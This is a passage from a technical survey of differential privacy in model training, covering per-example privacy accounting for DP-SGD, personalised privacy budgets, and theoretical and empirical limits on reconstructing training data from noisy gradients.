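Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated a separate epsilon for every training example in several datasets. Measuring every example's gradient at every step would have been too slow, so they measured the length of each gradient three times per pass through the data and used each measurement until the next one. They also rounded each length to the nearest hundredth of the clipping length. For CIFAR-10, this left 100 possible privacy losses to calculate per step instead of about 10 million, and cut the time for that calculation from seven hours to less than three seconds. For 1,000 examples that they tracked exactly, the estimates had a correlation above 0.99 with the true values.

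| Dataset | 10th percentile | 30th percentile | Median | 70th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.68 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 2.71 | 4.89 | 6.73 | 7.69 | 7.82 |

On CIFAR-10, the values ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% of the examples were at the worst-case value, compared with only about 3% on MNIST. Digits are easier to classify, so the model soon predicts most of them well and their gradients shrink.

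The worst-case epsilon therefore describes the leakage of a typical digit poorly but that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph fairly well. If an attacker starts with a 1% belief that an example was in the training data, an epsilon of 0.43 allows that belief to rise to 1.5%, while an epsilon of 6.73 allows it to rise to 89%. Even with individual accounting, the guarantee for most of these photographs remains weak.

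Examples with a high loss at the end of training usually had a high epsilon too, so the classes that the model recognised worst also had the weakest privacy. In CIFAR-10, accuracy was lowest for cats and highest for cars, and the average epsilon was 44% higher for cats than for cars. In a model that predicted gender from photographs of faces, accuracy was lowest for Asian faces and highest for Indian faces, and the average epsilon was 35% higher for Asian faces than for Indian faces. A common remedy for low accuracy is to give a group's examples more weight in training, but Yu and colleagues warn that this would increase the difference in privacy.

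Attacks show the same pattern. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, measured how well an attacker could detect individual MNIST images, then averaged the results for each of the ten digits. They scored attacks from 0 to 100 points by how far they beat guessing. The gap between the most and least exposed digits was 4.9 points with ordinary training and 3.5 with DP-SGD. Two older audits of the same models, which did not choose a separate threshold for each example, found smaller gaps and no improvement from DP-SGD. Yang and colleagues set each example's threshold using the same runs they scored, which probably inflates all the scores but should affect the gap less.

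They also confirmed that groups with longer gradients were more exposed. Giving each group its own clipping length narrowed the gap. But a shorter clipping length also reduces a group's influence on the model, which is a serious drawback if the model already serves that group badly. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) takes a similar approach to generating artificial records, and gives less weight to unusual records because attacks on them succeed more often.

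### Averaging over possible training runs

Yu and colleagues' values apply to the sequence of models that one training run produced. In *Gradients Look Alike*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023) object that this is weaker than a per-instance guarantee, which has to cover the randomness of the whole run. With different noise, the model might have fit the same example less well, and the example's gradients would then have been longer.

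Thudi and colleagues proved a composition theorem that bounds the total leak about an example by a kind of average of the leak at each step. The average is taken over all the ways training could have gone, with extra weight on runs that leak more. A run that leaks a lot but is very unlikely therefore adds little to the bound. Estimating the average requires training repeatedly, and they used ten runs for their MNIST results.

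For many examples, the privacy loss per step fell well below the worst case as training progressed. In some cases, the total epsilon improved more than tenfold. On CIFAR-10, the privacy loss per step for some examples late in training was several orders of magnitude below the worst case, and correctly classified examples had lower privacy loss on average than misclassified ones. In the first few steps, the new bound was sometimes worse than the standard one because the theorem requires a stricter measure of privacy loss there.

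These results help explain why audits find so little leakage from ordinary examples. Unlike a failed attack, a low upper bound limits every attack that tries to tell whether that example was in that dataset. The bounds here rest on estimates from a few runs, so they are strong evidence rather than proof.

More noise sometimes reduced the privacy loss of the best-protected examples by less than the standard theory suggests. For the tenth of MNIST examples with the lowest privacy loss, that loss was a far smaller fraction of the worst-case bound when the model was trained with a worst-case epsilon of 10 (less noise) than with an epsilon of 1. A likely reason is that a model trained with less noise learns these examples sooner, and their gradients then almost vanish.

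### Hiding among similar examples

An example with a long gradient can still make little difference to an average. Suppose a batch contains 127 examples with identical gradients of length 1, and an attacker wants to know whether a 128th example with the same gradient was added. The mean gradient is the same either way, but the length of the sum grows from 127 to 128, the largest change one example can cause when gradients are clipped to length 1.

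Thudi and colleagues describe this effect with a "sensitivity distribution". They draw many random batches from the dataset and record how far the update moves when the example is added to each one. If the update is a mean, this distance varies from batch to batch and is often tiny for an example that resembles many others. If the update is a sum, the distance always equals the length of the example's clipped gradient.

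DP-SGD divides the sum of the clipped gradients by a fixed number, so an example with a long gradient gets no direct protection from similar ones. Dividing by the actual number of examples in the batch would make the worst case much worse. Adding a second example to a batch of one could then move the mean by up to the full clipping length. Dividing by a fixed 128 limits the movement to 1/128 of that.

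For updates that use the mean, Thudi and colleagues' per-step bounds in the middle and at the end of training were more than ten times better than the worst case. The bounds also improved with larger batches, because the means of larger batches differ less from one another. Updates that use the sum instead become less private as the sampling rate rises. But Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that the mean needs too much noise to be practical if the standard guarantee must also hold. In DP-SGD as people use it today, similar examples probably reduce an example's leakage mostly indirectly, by teaching the model to predict it well, which makes its gradient smaller.

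### An individual epsilon is private information

If a hospital announced that Anna's individual epsilon for its count of diabetics was zero, it would reveal that the count did not include her. Feldman and Zrnic point out that an individual bound is not by itself a formal privacy guarantee, because its value depends on the sensitive data.

A person's value can also reveal other people's data. Redberg and Wang (2021), in *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy*, give an example that uses the privacy loss for the result actually published, which is the size of the logarithm of the evidence ratio. Suppose a hospital has 40 diabetics and publishes a count of 42.3 after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. An outsider knows that she is not in the data, and the hospital tells her how much that result would reveal about her presence. If $Q$ is the true count, her loss is

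$$\frac{|2(42.3-Q)-1|}{2\times 5^2}=0.072 .$$

Solving for $Q$ gives 40 or 43.6. The count must be a whole number, so she knows it is exactly 40 despite the noise.

Wang therefore recommended that the organisation keep per-instance values confidential, even from the people who contributed the data. Yu and colleagues argue that telling people their own values is safe in DP-SGD. The two positions are compatible because the outsider's loss depended on the true count, whereas a gradient length depends only on the model and the person's own record. Anyone with the sequence of models, which the standard guarantee treats as public, could already calculate their own value.

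An organisation can also publish summaries of the individual values. Yu and colleagues released the average and several percentiles with a further epsilon of 0.1, and the errors averaged about 1%. For certain simpler models, Redberg and Wang developed a function that the organisation can publish once. Anyone can then enter their own data to get a bound on their own loss. They add noise when constructing the function, so people can't recover the protected data by pooling their answers.

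Using the values to change the training can also leak information. A company might calculate everyone's epsilon, remove the most exposed records and train again. The new model would still depend on the removed records, because they affected the choice of what to remove, and the accounting for the second run would not cover that. Reducing the noise because the records turn out to be easy to protect causes the same problem.

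### When the other records change

Wang's analysis of linear regression shows how much a person's protection can depend on other people's data. The protection depends partly on how badly a model trained without the person would predict their outcome, and partly on their leverage, a measure of how unusual their attributes are in the dataset. Suppose a model has a separate weight for each village. If ten people come from one village, each has a leverage of 1/10. If nine of them withdraw their data, the remaining person has a leverage of 1, and their data alone determines the village's weight.

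Yu and colleagues warn that deletion requests could have this effect in neural networks too. If people with high values are more likely to ask for deletion, those who remain in the same group may become even more exposed. An organisation that retrains after deletions would have to recalculate everyone's value, and some people would find that the figure they had relied on was now too low. The standard epsilon stays the same if the retraining uses the same settings, although the old and new models together reveal more than either alone.

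A strong per-instance guarantee could make some retraining after deletions unnecessary, since the model would have been almost the same without the person's data. Thudi and colleagues propose retraining only when the differences from successive deletions add up to more than a set limit. But calculating these differences requires several training runs, so for now this would not save compute compared with retraining each time.

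Per-instance values also don't cover datasets that an attacker has altered. Someone who can add mislabelled copies of a photograph might stop the model from learning it, which would keep the photograph's gradient large throughout training. Thudi and colleagues limit their conclusion to attackers without enough control over the training data. An individual value that covers every possible dataset would avoid this problem, but for linear regression it can be infinite for everyone. Wang describes the per-instance version as a tool for analysing a mechanism, not a replacement for differential privacy.

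### Letting people choose their own epsilon

Some systems let each person choose an epsilon before training and guarantee that value. Unlike a measured epsilon, the guarantee does not depend on the data. *INO-SGD* (2026) describes two ways to enforce it. SAMPLE puts the records of people who chose a smaller epsilon into fewer batches, while SCALE uses a shorter clipping length for their gradients.

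Kaiser and colleagues showed that, under SAMPLE, other people's choices can increase a person's risk even though that person's epsilon and delta still hold. SAMPLE keeps the average batch size fixed and adds the same noise for everyone. If many people choose a small epsilon, it samples their records less often and everyone else's more often to fill the batches. It then adjusts the noise so that each person's epsilon still holds.

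Records with different sampling rates and noise levels can have the same epsilon and delta but different trade-off curves. A record that rarely enters a batch, with little noise added, usually reveals almost nothing but occasionally gives strong evidence of its presence. A record that enters often, with more noise, gives weak evidence many times. When delta is tiny, epsilon mainly limits the rare cases of strong evidence, so it can be the same for both records even though the second is easier to detect in a typical run.

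Kaiser and colleagues calculated this effect for a person with an epsilon of 8 and a delta of $10^{-12}$ in a dataset of 50,000. The largest possible gap between an attacker's true and false positive rates ranged from 0.15 to 0.4, depending on the privacy levels the others chose. This corresponds to a $\mu$ between about 0.4 and 1.1 on the Gaussian scale.

An attacker could cause such a shift on purpose. In the experiment, a dishonest organiser left the target's epsilon at 32 and lowered everyone else's from 32 to 4. The team tried this on 1,000 people in a dataset of credit card customers, training 256,000 models. The attack made 62% of the targets easier to detect, but some of the smaller increases in detectability may be due to chance because each measurement used only 64 models.

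A group of participants could attempt the same attack by all choosing a very small epsilon. For example, four of five participating hospitals might expose the fifth this way. Kaiser and colleagues did not test this version, but they expect its effect to grow with the share of the data the group controls. The colluders would have to accept a less accurate model.

The experiments exaggerate the risk in most real systems. The team chose an unusually small delta to make the effect easier to measure, and an epsilon of 32 provides almost no privacy guarantee. The flaw is still real, because people who choose an epsilon reasonably expect their risk to depend on that choice alone.

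SCALE largely avoids the problem, because a person's trade-off curve depends only on the ratio of their clipping length to the noise. In the comparison experiments, the effect of other people's choices was about a tenth as large as with SAMPLE. But earlier work found that SAMPLE usually gives more accurate models. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding to the promise a third number that limits how far a person's trade-off curve may move from the one they would have if everyone had chosen the same epsilon. If SAMPLE would exceed that limit, the organiser could switch to SCALE or add public records to the dataset to balance the choices.

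## From detecting a record to reconstructing it

The guarantees so far limit how well an attacker can tell whether a known record was in the dataset. Often the attacker instead wants to learn the contents of a record they don't have. On a social network, for example, an attacker can usually see who is a member but can't read their private messages. Recovering a message or a photograph takes far more information than answering a yes-or-no question, so a guarantee that barely limits membership inference may still prevent reconstruction.

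### How far a release can improve a guess

Suppose an attacker knows every record except one and tries to guess what the missing record contains. Let $\kappa$ be the probability that the attacker's best guess succeeds without the release. With the release, the attacker's guess depends on the output. For each possible record $z$, let $E_z$ be the set of outputs that would lead the attacker to guess $z$ correctly. If $D$ contains the other records, pure differential privacy requires

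$$\Pr[M(D\cup\{z\})\in E_z]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in E_z].$$

Now average both sides over the records that the attacker considers possible. The left side becomes the attacker's success rate. On the right, the mechanism never used the missing record, so its output can't help the attacker, and the guess succeeds with probability at most $\kappa$. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{success with the release}]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\kappa .$$

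With an $\varepsilon$ of 8, the release can multiply a guess's chance of success by at most 2,981. A guess with a one-in-a-million chance without the release then succeeds at most 0.3% of the time. For a guess with a one-in-ten chance, the formula gives 298, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Applying the definition to failures instead limits the chance of success to 99.97%, which is barely more useful.

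The same guarantee can therefore protect a secret from one attacker but not another. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, give the example of a photograph of a car whose licence plate has four digits. The attacker wants only the number, which has 10,000 possible values, so with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 the attacker succeeds at most 30% of the time. If the attacker already knows two of the digits, only 100 values remain and the bound becomes useless.

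The bound also depends on what counts as a successful reconstruction. An attacker may need only a recognisable likeness, which a blind guess is more likely to produce than an exact copy. Accepting a likeness as success therefore raises $\kappa$ and weakens the bound.

### Reading the limit from the trade-off curve

Gaussian noise has no finite $\varepsilon$ when $\delta$ is zero, so the formula above doesn't apply to DP-SGD. Hayes and colleagues replaced it with a bound based on the full distribution of the noisy gradients. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, showed that one expression covers several kinds of attack. If $f$ is the mechanism's trade-off curve, then

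$$\Pr[\text{success}]\;\le\;1-f(\kappa).$$

If an attacker could guess a record with probability $\kappa$ without the released output, then with the output the guess succeeds with probability at most the true positive rate of the best membership test at a false positive rate of $\kappa$. This is because any guesser can be used as a membership test. Someone who knows the record answers "in" whenever the guess is right, which happens with probability at most $\kappa$ if the record is absent.

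Under $\mu$-Gaussian differential privacy, the limit is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa)+\mu)$. The table shows how much it depends on what the attacker could guess beforehand.

| Chance of guessing without the release | $\mu=1$ | $\mu=3$ | $\mu=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 39% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 24% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.009% | 4% | 89% |
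| 1 in a trillion | under 0.001% | 0.003% | 15% |

A $\mu$ of 3 gives almost no protection against membership inference, yet it holds a one-in-a-million guess to 4%.

### Picking from a shortlist

To test whether real attacks reach this limit, Hayes and colleagues gave their attacker a shortlist of candidates that included the true record. The attacker also knew every other record and saw every noisy gradient. At each step, the attacker subtracts the known records' gradients and measures how far the remainder points along each candidate's gradient, then picks the candidate with the highest total summed over all steps. Membership inference against DP-SGD uses the same measurement, but for a single target record.

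The true record's total is on average $\mu$ standard deviations above zero, where $\mu$ is the same as in membership inference and is at most $\sqrt T/\sigma$ if every record is in every batch. If a wrong candidate's gradients are perpendicular to the target's, its total is centered on zero.

The team tested the attack on a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They trained its last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker had ten candidates to choose from.

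| $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=0.00001$ | Accuracy of the classifier | Limit on picking the right one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 16% |
| 10 | 89% | 76% |
| 100 | 91% | nearly 100% |
| no privacy | 94% | none |

The attack came very close to the limit at all three values of $\varepsilon$. On MNIST, it stayed fairly close for shortlists of up to 1,024 candidates when $\varepsilon$ was below 10. It also worked about equally well on networks with 8,000 and 800,000 parameters, because the attacker looks only along the candidates' gradients and ignores the noise in other directions.

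Knowing the other records was essential to this attack. When the attacker did not subtract their gradients, the attack became slightly weaker with four other records in the training set and no better than guessing with 128. A better attack might recover some of that loss, but the close match between attack and bound applies only to an attacker who knows the rest of the dataset, as in the audits of membership inference.

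### The same epsilon, different success

Hayes and colleagues also found that $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ do not determine how often reconstruction succeeds. They trained MNIST classifiers for 100 steps with $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. They varied the chance that a record would enter each batch and adjusted the noise to keep the guarantee the same. The attacker again had ten candidates.

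| Chance of entering each batch | Upper limit on success | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 15% |
| 99% | 35% | 32% |

This happens because settings with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ can have different trade-off curves, which is also what makes Kaiser and colleagues' attack on personal privacy levels possible. If a record has a 1% chance of entering each batch, it has a 37% chance of never entering one over about 100 batches, in which case the attacker can only guess.

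The success of a one-in-ten guess depends on the curve at a false positive rate of 10%, where the two settings differ greatly. To limit reconstruction, an organisation therefore has to calculate the whole curve and read it at the right $\kappa$.

### Starting from nothing

An attacker with a shortlist that contains the target's photograph has a large advantage. Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, studied an attacker who knows only how many numbers the record contains. This attacker is otherwise very powerful. It is a dishonest server that replaces the client's model with a single layer whose loss is the weighted sum of the inputs. The gradient of that loss with respect to the weights is the input itself, so without noise the server receives the image.

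With DP-SGD, the server receives the image scaled down to length $C$, plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ in every entry. An image of $N$ pixels spreads its length over all of them, so a typical pixel has a size of only about $C/\sqrt N$. Ziller and colleagues show that the expected correlation between the received image and the true one is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1+N\sigma^2}} ,$$

and that averaging $T$ gradients of the same image divides $\sigma^2$ by $T$. The table compares this attacker with one who picks from ten candidates, when $\sigma$ is 1 and the record is in every batch.

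| Pixels | Gradients observed | Limit on picking the right one of ten | Highest expected correlation from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 38.9% | 30.2% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 38.9% | 3.2% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 38.9% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 97.0% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The two measures are not directly comparable, since one is a probability and the other a correlation, but they depend very differently on the size of the image. An attacker choosing between candidates can combine the evidence from all the pixels into one score per candidate, while an attacker reconstructing the image without candidates has to estimate each pixel separately, from a signal much weaker than the noise. With $\mu=\sqrt T/\sigma$, a correlation of 0.7 requires a $\mu$ of about $\sqrt N$, or 32 for 1,000 pixels, whereas a $\mu$ of 3 is enough to pick the right candidate out of ten 96% of the time.

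Most real attackers fall between these two. Someone who knows that the image is a chest X-ray can rule out nearly all arrangements of pixels, though not as many as someone with a shortlist. Ziller and colleagues' formulas describe the raw output of one attack, before the attacker uses any knowledge of what images look like, so they don't limit what an attacker with such knowledge can achieve. For example, with $C$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 1, their lower bound on the squared error is 1 per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker who ignored the gradient and submitted a uniform mid-grey image would have an error of at most 0.25 per pixel.

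Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, proved a limit that covers every attack, including attacks by someone who knows all the other records. They measure privacy by $\rho$, which for Gaussian noise is $\mu^2/2$. The release can give the attacker at most $\rho$ units of information about the missing record, where one unit is about 1.44 bits. If the record consists of $d$ independent normal numbers with mean zero, the attacker's mean squared error, as a share of their variance, is at least

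$$e^{-2\rho/d}.$$

When $\rho$ is a tenth of $d$, the attacker's error is at least 82% of what it would have been without the release. Accurate reconstruction is therefore impossible when $\rho$ is far below $d$. The team also constructed an attack on a private version of linear regression, showing that accurate reconstruction becomes feasible when $\rho$ is far above $d$. Membership inference is already possible when $\rho$ is well above 1.

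The $\rho$ at which the change occurs depends on how many effective dimensions the data has, given what the attacker knows. If all the images lie in an $s$-dimensional space that the attacker knows, the change occurs at a $\rho$ of about $s$. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a photograph has far fewer effective dimensions than pixels.

Hayes and colleagues' earlier experiments roughly fit this theory. The researchers also tried an attack without a shortlist, which searched for an image whose gradients matched the noisy ones. It began to work at an $\varepsilon$ between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Setting $\rho$ equal to those counts gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 950 for MNIST and 3,400 for CIFAR-10 at a $\delta$ of 0.00001. The agreement may be partly luck,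 because a better search could have succeeded at a lower $\varepsilon$.

### Inverting noisy gradients

Recent experiments have tested how much noise it takes to stop gradient inversion in practice. In *Differential Privacy*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a single handwritten digit from its gradient. They recovered a recognisable digit when no noise was added, but only noise with DP-SGD at an $\varepsilon$ of 8.

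This is weak evidence that an $\varepsilon$ of 8 is necessary, or that it is enough against better attacks. The search was unstable even without noise, and the researchers had to start from network weights for which it was known to work. Theory also suggests that an attacker with no shortlist would fail even at a much higher $\varepsilon$.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also tested a method that Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal had proposed as a more efficient form of differential privacy. It adds a penalty to the loss instead of clipping gradients and adding noise. The attack recovered the digit as well as it did without any protection. The penalty as they describe it contains no randomness, so the gradient is still an exact function of the data and can't satisfy differential privacy with any useful $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a valid guarantee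 failed, although they interpret it as a gap between a formal guarantee and practical protection.

Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, located more precisely the point at which reconstruction fails. Their attacker is a server that follows the protocol, sees one gradient from a batch of 32 images and has no similar images to learn from. It searches for a batch that fits the gradient, and narrows the search using the fact that a fully connected layer's gradient consists of weighted sums of that layer's inputs. They clipped each image's gradient to length 1 and raised the noise in steps. They report $\sigma$ but not $\varepsilon$, so the table gives the $\varepsilon$ that follows from Dong and colleagues' exact conversion for one gradient and a $\delta$ of 0.00001, assuming the attacker knows which batch the image would be in.

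| Network and images | Most noise at which some images were recognisable | Corresponding $\varepsilon$ | Next noise level, where recovery failed | Corresponding $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers, CIFAR-10 | $\sigma=0.0046$ | 25,000 | $\sigma=0.0082$ | 8,000 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | $\sigma=0.0026$ | 78,000 | $\sigma=0.0046$ | 25,000 |

An $\varepsilon$ of 8 for a single gradient would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.6, or 130 times the noise at which the CIFAR-10 images were still recognisable. This attack therefore failed at noise levels far too low to give any meaningful formal guarantee.

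An attacker could do better in at least two ways. A server that receives many gradients from the same images could combine them, which helps because $\mu$ grows with the square root of their number. It could also use a generative model trained on similar pictures, which Bouros and Liavas excluded. Reconstruction quality also varies within a batch, which the average result doesn't show. The noise limits in the table are for the best reconstructions, and most images in those batches came out worse.

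### Can a very large epsilon be enough?

Results like these have led some researchers to recommend values of $\varepsilon$ that most specialists would regard as meaningless. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* that hospitals reject differential privacy because it makes diagnoses less accurate, and then train models with no protection. They call this negligent because even a tiny amount of noise can stop reconstruction with little loss of accuracy.

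The experiments used models trained on three collections of medical images. The attacker was a dishonest server that could alter the model but had never seen the images. An attack counted as a success if the reconstructed image was more than 80% similar to a real one on a standard scale. The table gives the models' scores, where 100 is perfect.

| Task | $\varepsilon=8$ | Very large $\varepsilon$ | No privacy |
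|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying 1.3 million scans | 68.8 | 70.8 ($\varepsilon=10^{12}$) | 71.8 |
| Classifying 10,000 images of skin lesions | 37.5 | 52.0 ($\varepsilon=10^{9}$) | 51.7 |
| Outlining liver tumours in 131 CT scans | 3.0 | 29.7 ($\varepsilon=10^{9}$) | 28.4 |

The attack recovered every image when training was not private and none when it used DP-SGD, even at the largest $\varepsilon$, where the worst-case limit on reconstruction was 100%. For the liver scans, an $\varepsilon$ of 8 made the model useless, so the realistic choice was between a very large $\varepsilon$ and no differential privacy.

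The experiments are a good argument for adding at least some noise. They don't show that an $\varepsilon$ of a billion is safe, because a guarantee that weak rules out no attack, and the only evidence of safety is that one attack failed. The noise in the attack on the liver scans had a $\sigma$ of 0.0054, close to the level at which Bouros and Liavas still recovered some small photographs. CT scans should be harder to recover because they contain far more numbers than small photographs, but how much harder is unknown.

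Cairney-Leeming and colleagues' theorem gives large budgets a firmer basis because it covers attacks not yet invented. It could justify an $\varepsilon$ in the hundreds for data with many thousands of effective dimensions. To use it, a hospital would have to estimate how many effective dimensions its scans still have for an attacker who knows a lot about anatomy. It would also have to accept that the theorem bounds the average error over the whole image, so a small but important part might still leak.

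The main objection is that many secrets contain much less information than an image. Membership in a hospital's dataset, for example, can reveal a diagnosis that a patient's scan alone does not. Ziller and colleagues think membership inference has little practical relevance, because an attacker who already has the scan would have no reason to attack the model. But they accept that a smaller $\varepsilon$ is necessary where membership must stay secret.

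Attribute inference is a problem even when membership is public. An attacker who knows everything about a patient except one yes-or-no fact needs only one bit, just as in membership inference. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the attacker can be right up to 98% of the time at an $\varepsilon$ of 10 with Gaussian noise, which corresponds to a $\mu$ of 2. With the same noise, a guess that had a one-in-a-million chance of being right beforehand has at most a 0.3% chance. A hospital could make it nearly impossible to recover a patient's scan and still expose whether the patient has HIV.

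Kulynych and colleagues analysed the state-level results of the 2020 US census, which have an $\varepsilon$ of 10.6 at a $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$. By a standard calculation from those two numbers, the release could raise an attacker's success rate by more than 99 percentage points in the worst case. Using the full trade-off curve lowers that bound to 52 points. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they report a gain of less than 0.001 points.

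That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who calls everyone healthy is already right 99.99% of the time. Even publishing every diagnosis would raise overall accuracy by only 0.01 points. A limit on how often an attacker can detect people with the disease would protect them better. If the census's trade-off curve is roughly Gaussian, a worst-case gain of 52 points corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 1.4. The guarantee would then allow an attacker to detect about 40% of the people with the disease while wrongly flagging 5% of the others.

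Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could make a release look safer than it is by underestimating an attacker's chance of guessing the record before seeing the release. An $\varepsilon$ chosen only to prevent reconstruction depends on that estimate, so it can become too weak if an attacker learns more about the target from another source.

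## Average-case measures of gradient leakage

A hospital that wants to know how much a training run reveals about a typical scan can replace some of the worst cases in differential privacy with averages. It can average over the records a patient might have had, the outputs the mechanism might have produced, or both. It can also calculate how small changes to one actual record would alter the release.

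### Bits learned on average

Mutual information measures how much a release teaches an attacker on average. One way to derive it, which du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012) use in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, starts with an attacker who assigns a probability to every possible value of a secret $S$. The attacker then pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true value. Without the release, the lowest expected penalty is the entropy $H(S)$. With the released output $U$, it falls on average to $H(S\mid U)$. Mutual information is the difference:

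$$I(S;U)=H(S)-H(S\mid U).$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit of information is the bit. An attacker who rules out half of a set of equally likely candidates has learned one bit.

Unlike epsilon, mutual information depends on how common each secret is. Randomised response with 75% true answers has an epsilon of about 1.1 for any condition. A reply reveals an average of 0.19 bits about the person who gave it if half the population has the condition, but only 0.008 bits if 1% has it. In both cases, a "yes" triples the attacker's odds that the person has the condition. The average is lower for the rare condition because the attacker was already nearly sure that any given person didn't have it.

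### A budget of bits for a training run

In *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, Bourne and Allison (October 2026) used mutual information to bound what DP-SGD reveals about the content of one training example. They assumed an attacker who sees the model after every step and knows all the other records, but knows nothing about the target except the distribution the records came from.

The bits from successive steps add up. Let $r_t$ be the ratio by which the output of step $t$ would favour the target's presence if the attacker knew that the target, if present, was in that batch. If the target enters each batch with probability $q$, the total number of bits is at most

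$$\gamma=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{E}\big[\ln(1-q+q\,r_t)\big],$$

where the average is over the outputs of training with the target, and its gradient has the full clipping length. The trainer needs only the sampling rate, the noise level and the number of steps, and can calculate the limit before training.

When $q$ is small, each average is about $q^2(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)/2$. One run on handwritten digits had a sampling rate of 2.04%, a $\sigma$ of 1.11 and 4,900 steps. Over all the steps, this formula gives 1.84 bits, and the exact calculation gives 1.79. The run's epsilon was 8, which allows a single output to multiply an attacker's odds by up to 2,981, or 11.5 bits of evidence. The average is much lower because such outputs are rare.

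To turn bits into a reconstruction error, the method also needs the entropy of the data, which measures how varied the records are. If $h$ is the entropy of $k$ numbers that describe a record, any guess based on $\gamma$ bits has an expected squared error of at least

$$\frac{k}{2\pi e}\,2^{2(h-\gamma)/k},$$

apart from a correction for the fact that pixels take only whole-number values. Varied data raises the limit, and leaked bits lower it.

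Nobody can reliably estimate the entropy of a whole photograph from a few tens of thousands of examples. Bourne and Allison therefore rotate the image's coordinates, divide them into blocks of at most 32 numbers and estimate the average entropy of a block. They then apply the full $\gamma$ to every block, which is safe but pessimistic. For one run on celebrity photographs, they treat an attacker who learned 1.8 bits about a whole face as if the attacker had learned 1.8 bits about each of 768 blocks.

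The table gives their limits for a classifier that learned to predict whether a face was labelled male. Each error is a percentage of the error an attacker would make by always guessing the average image. Perceptual error measures the difference between the internal features that an image-recognition network computes for two pictures. It matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does.

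| Epsilon | Most bits revealed | Lowest pixel error | Lowest perceptual error | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 89% | 94% | 92.3% |
| 8 | 1.8 | 70% | 80% | 95.7% |
| 16 | 5.1 | 51% | 59% | 96.1% |
| 32 | 13.3 | 13% | 17% | 96.7% |
| 64 | 33.2 | 0% | 0% | 96.3% |

Without differential privacy, the classifier reached 97.1% accuracy. At an epsilon of 16, which specialists usually call weak, accuracy fell by one percentage point, and no attacker could reduce the average pixel error of a blind guess by more than half. This limit on all attackers is a better argument for a moderately large epsilon than the failure of one particular attack.

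The zeros in the last row don't mean that an attacker could reconstruct the faces. In a separate test with 8 bits of leakage, the lower limit on pixel error was 37%, but the attack only reached 77%. With 72 bits, it reached 71%. Part of the gap arises because the limit counts every block in full. DP-SGD also spreads the leaked bits over every direction of the gradient, and many of those directions are of little use for reconstruction. A better attack might close some of the gap, since this one could only output blends of faces it already had.

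The limit covers any attack, but only for an attacker whose knowledge fits the assumptions. Someone with another photograph of the same person starts with far less uncertainty than the entropy estimate implies. The limit also requires that the records be independent of one another and that the trainer not mix them during preprocessing, for example by subtracting the average training image.

### Which parts of a record leak

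Fisher information requires no assumption about how common each record is. Suppose a mechanism releases $g(x)$ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in every entry. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes, which gives the rate at which each entry of $g$ changes with each number in the record $x$. If $g$ is a gradient, $J$ describes how the gradient changes when the input changes. The Fisher information is

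$$I(x)=\frac{J^\top J}{s^2}.$$

A guess is unbiased if, for every possible record, its average over many runs of the mechanism equals the true record. The covariance matrix of any unbiased guess is at least $I(x)^{-1}$, by the Cramér–Rao bound.

Consider a record of two numbers between 0 and 1. The mechanism releases the first number and an S-shaped function of the second, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1:

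$$g(x_1,x_2)=\left(x_1,\ \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x_2-0.5)}}\right).$$

Changing either number from 0 to 1 moves the exact output by almost exactly 1, so the sensitivity to each is the same. For the record (0.3, 0.9), however, the slopes are very different:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.0067\end{pmatrix},\qquad I=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0.0045\end{pmatrix}.$$

An unbiased estimate of the first number has a standard deviation of at least 0.1. For the second number, the standard deviation is at least 15, because the S-curve is nearly flat at 0.9 and the noise hides small changes there.

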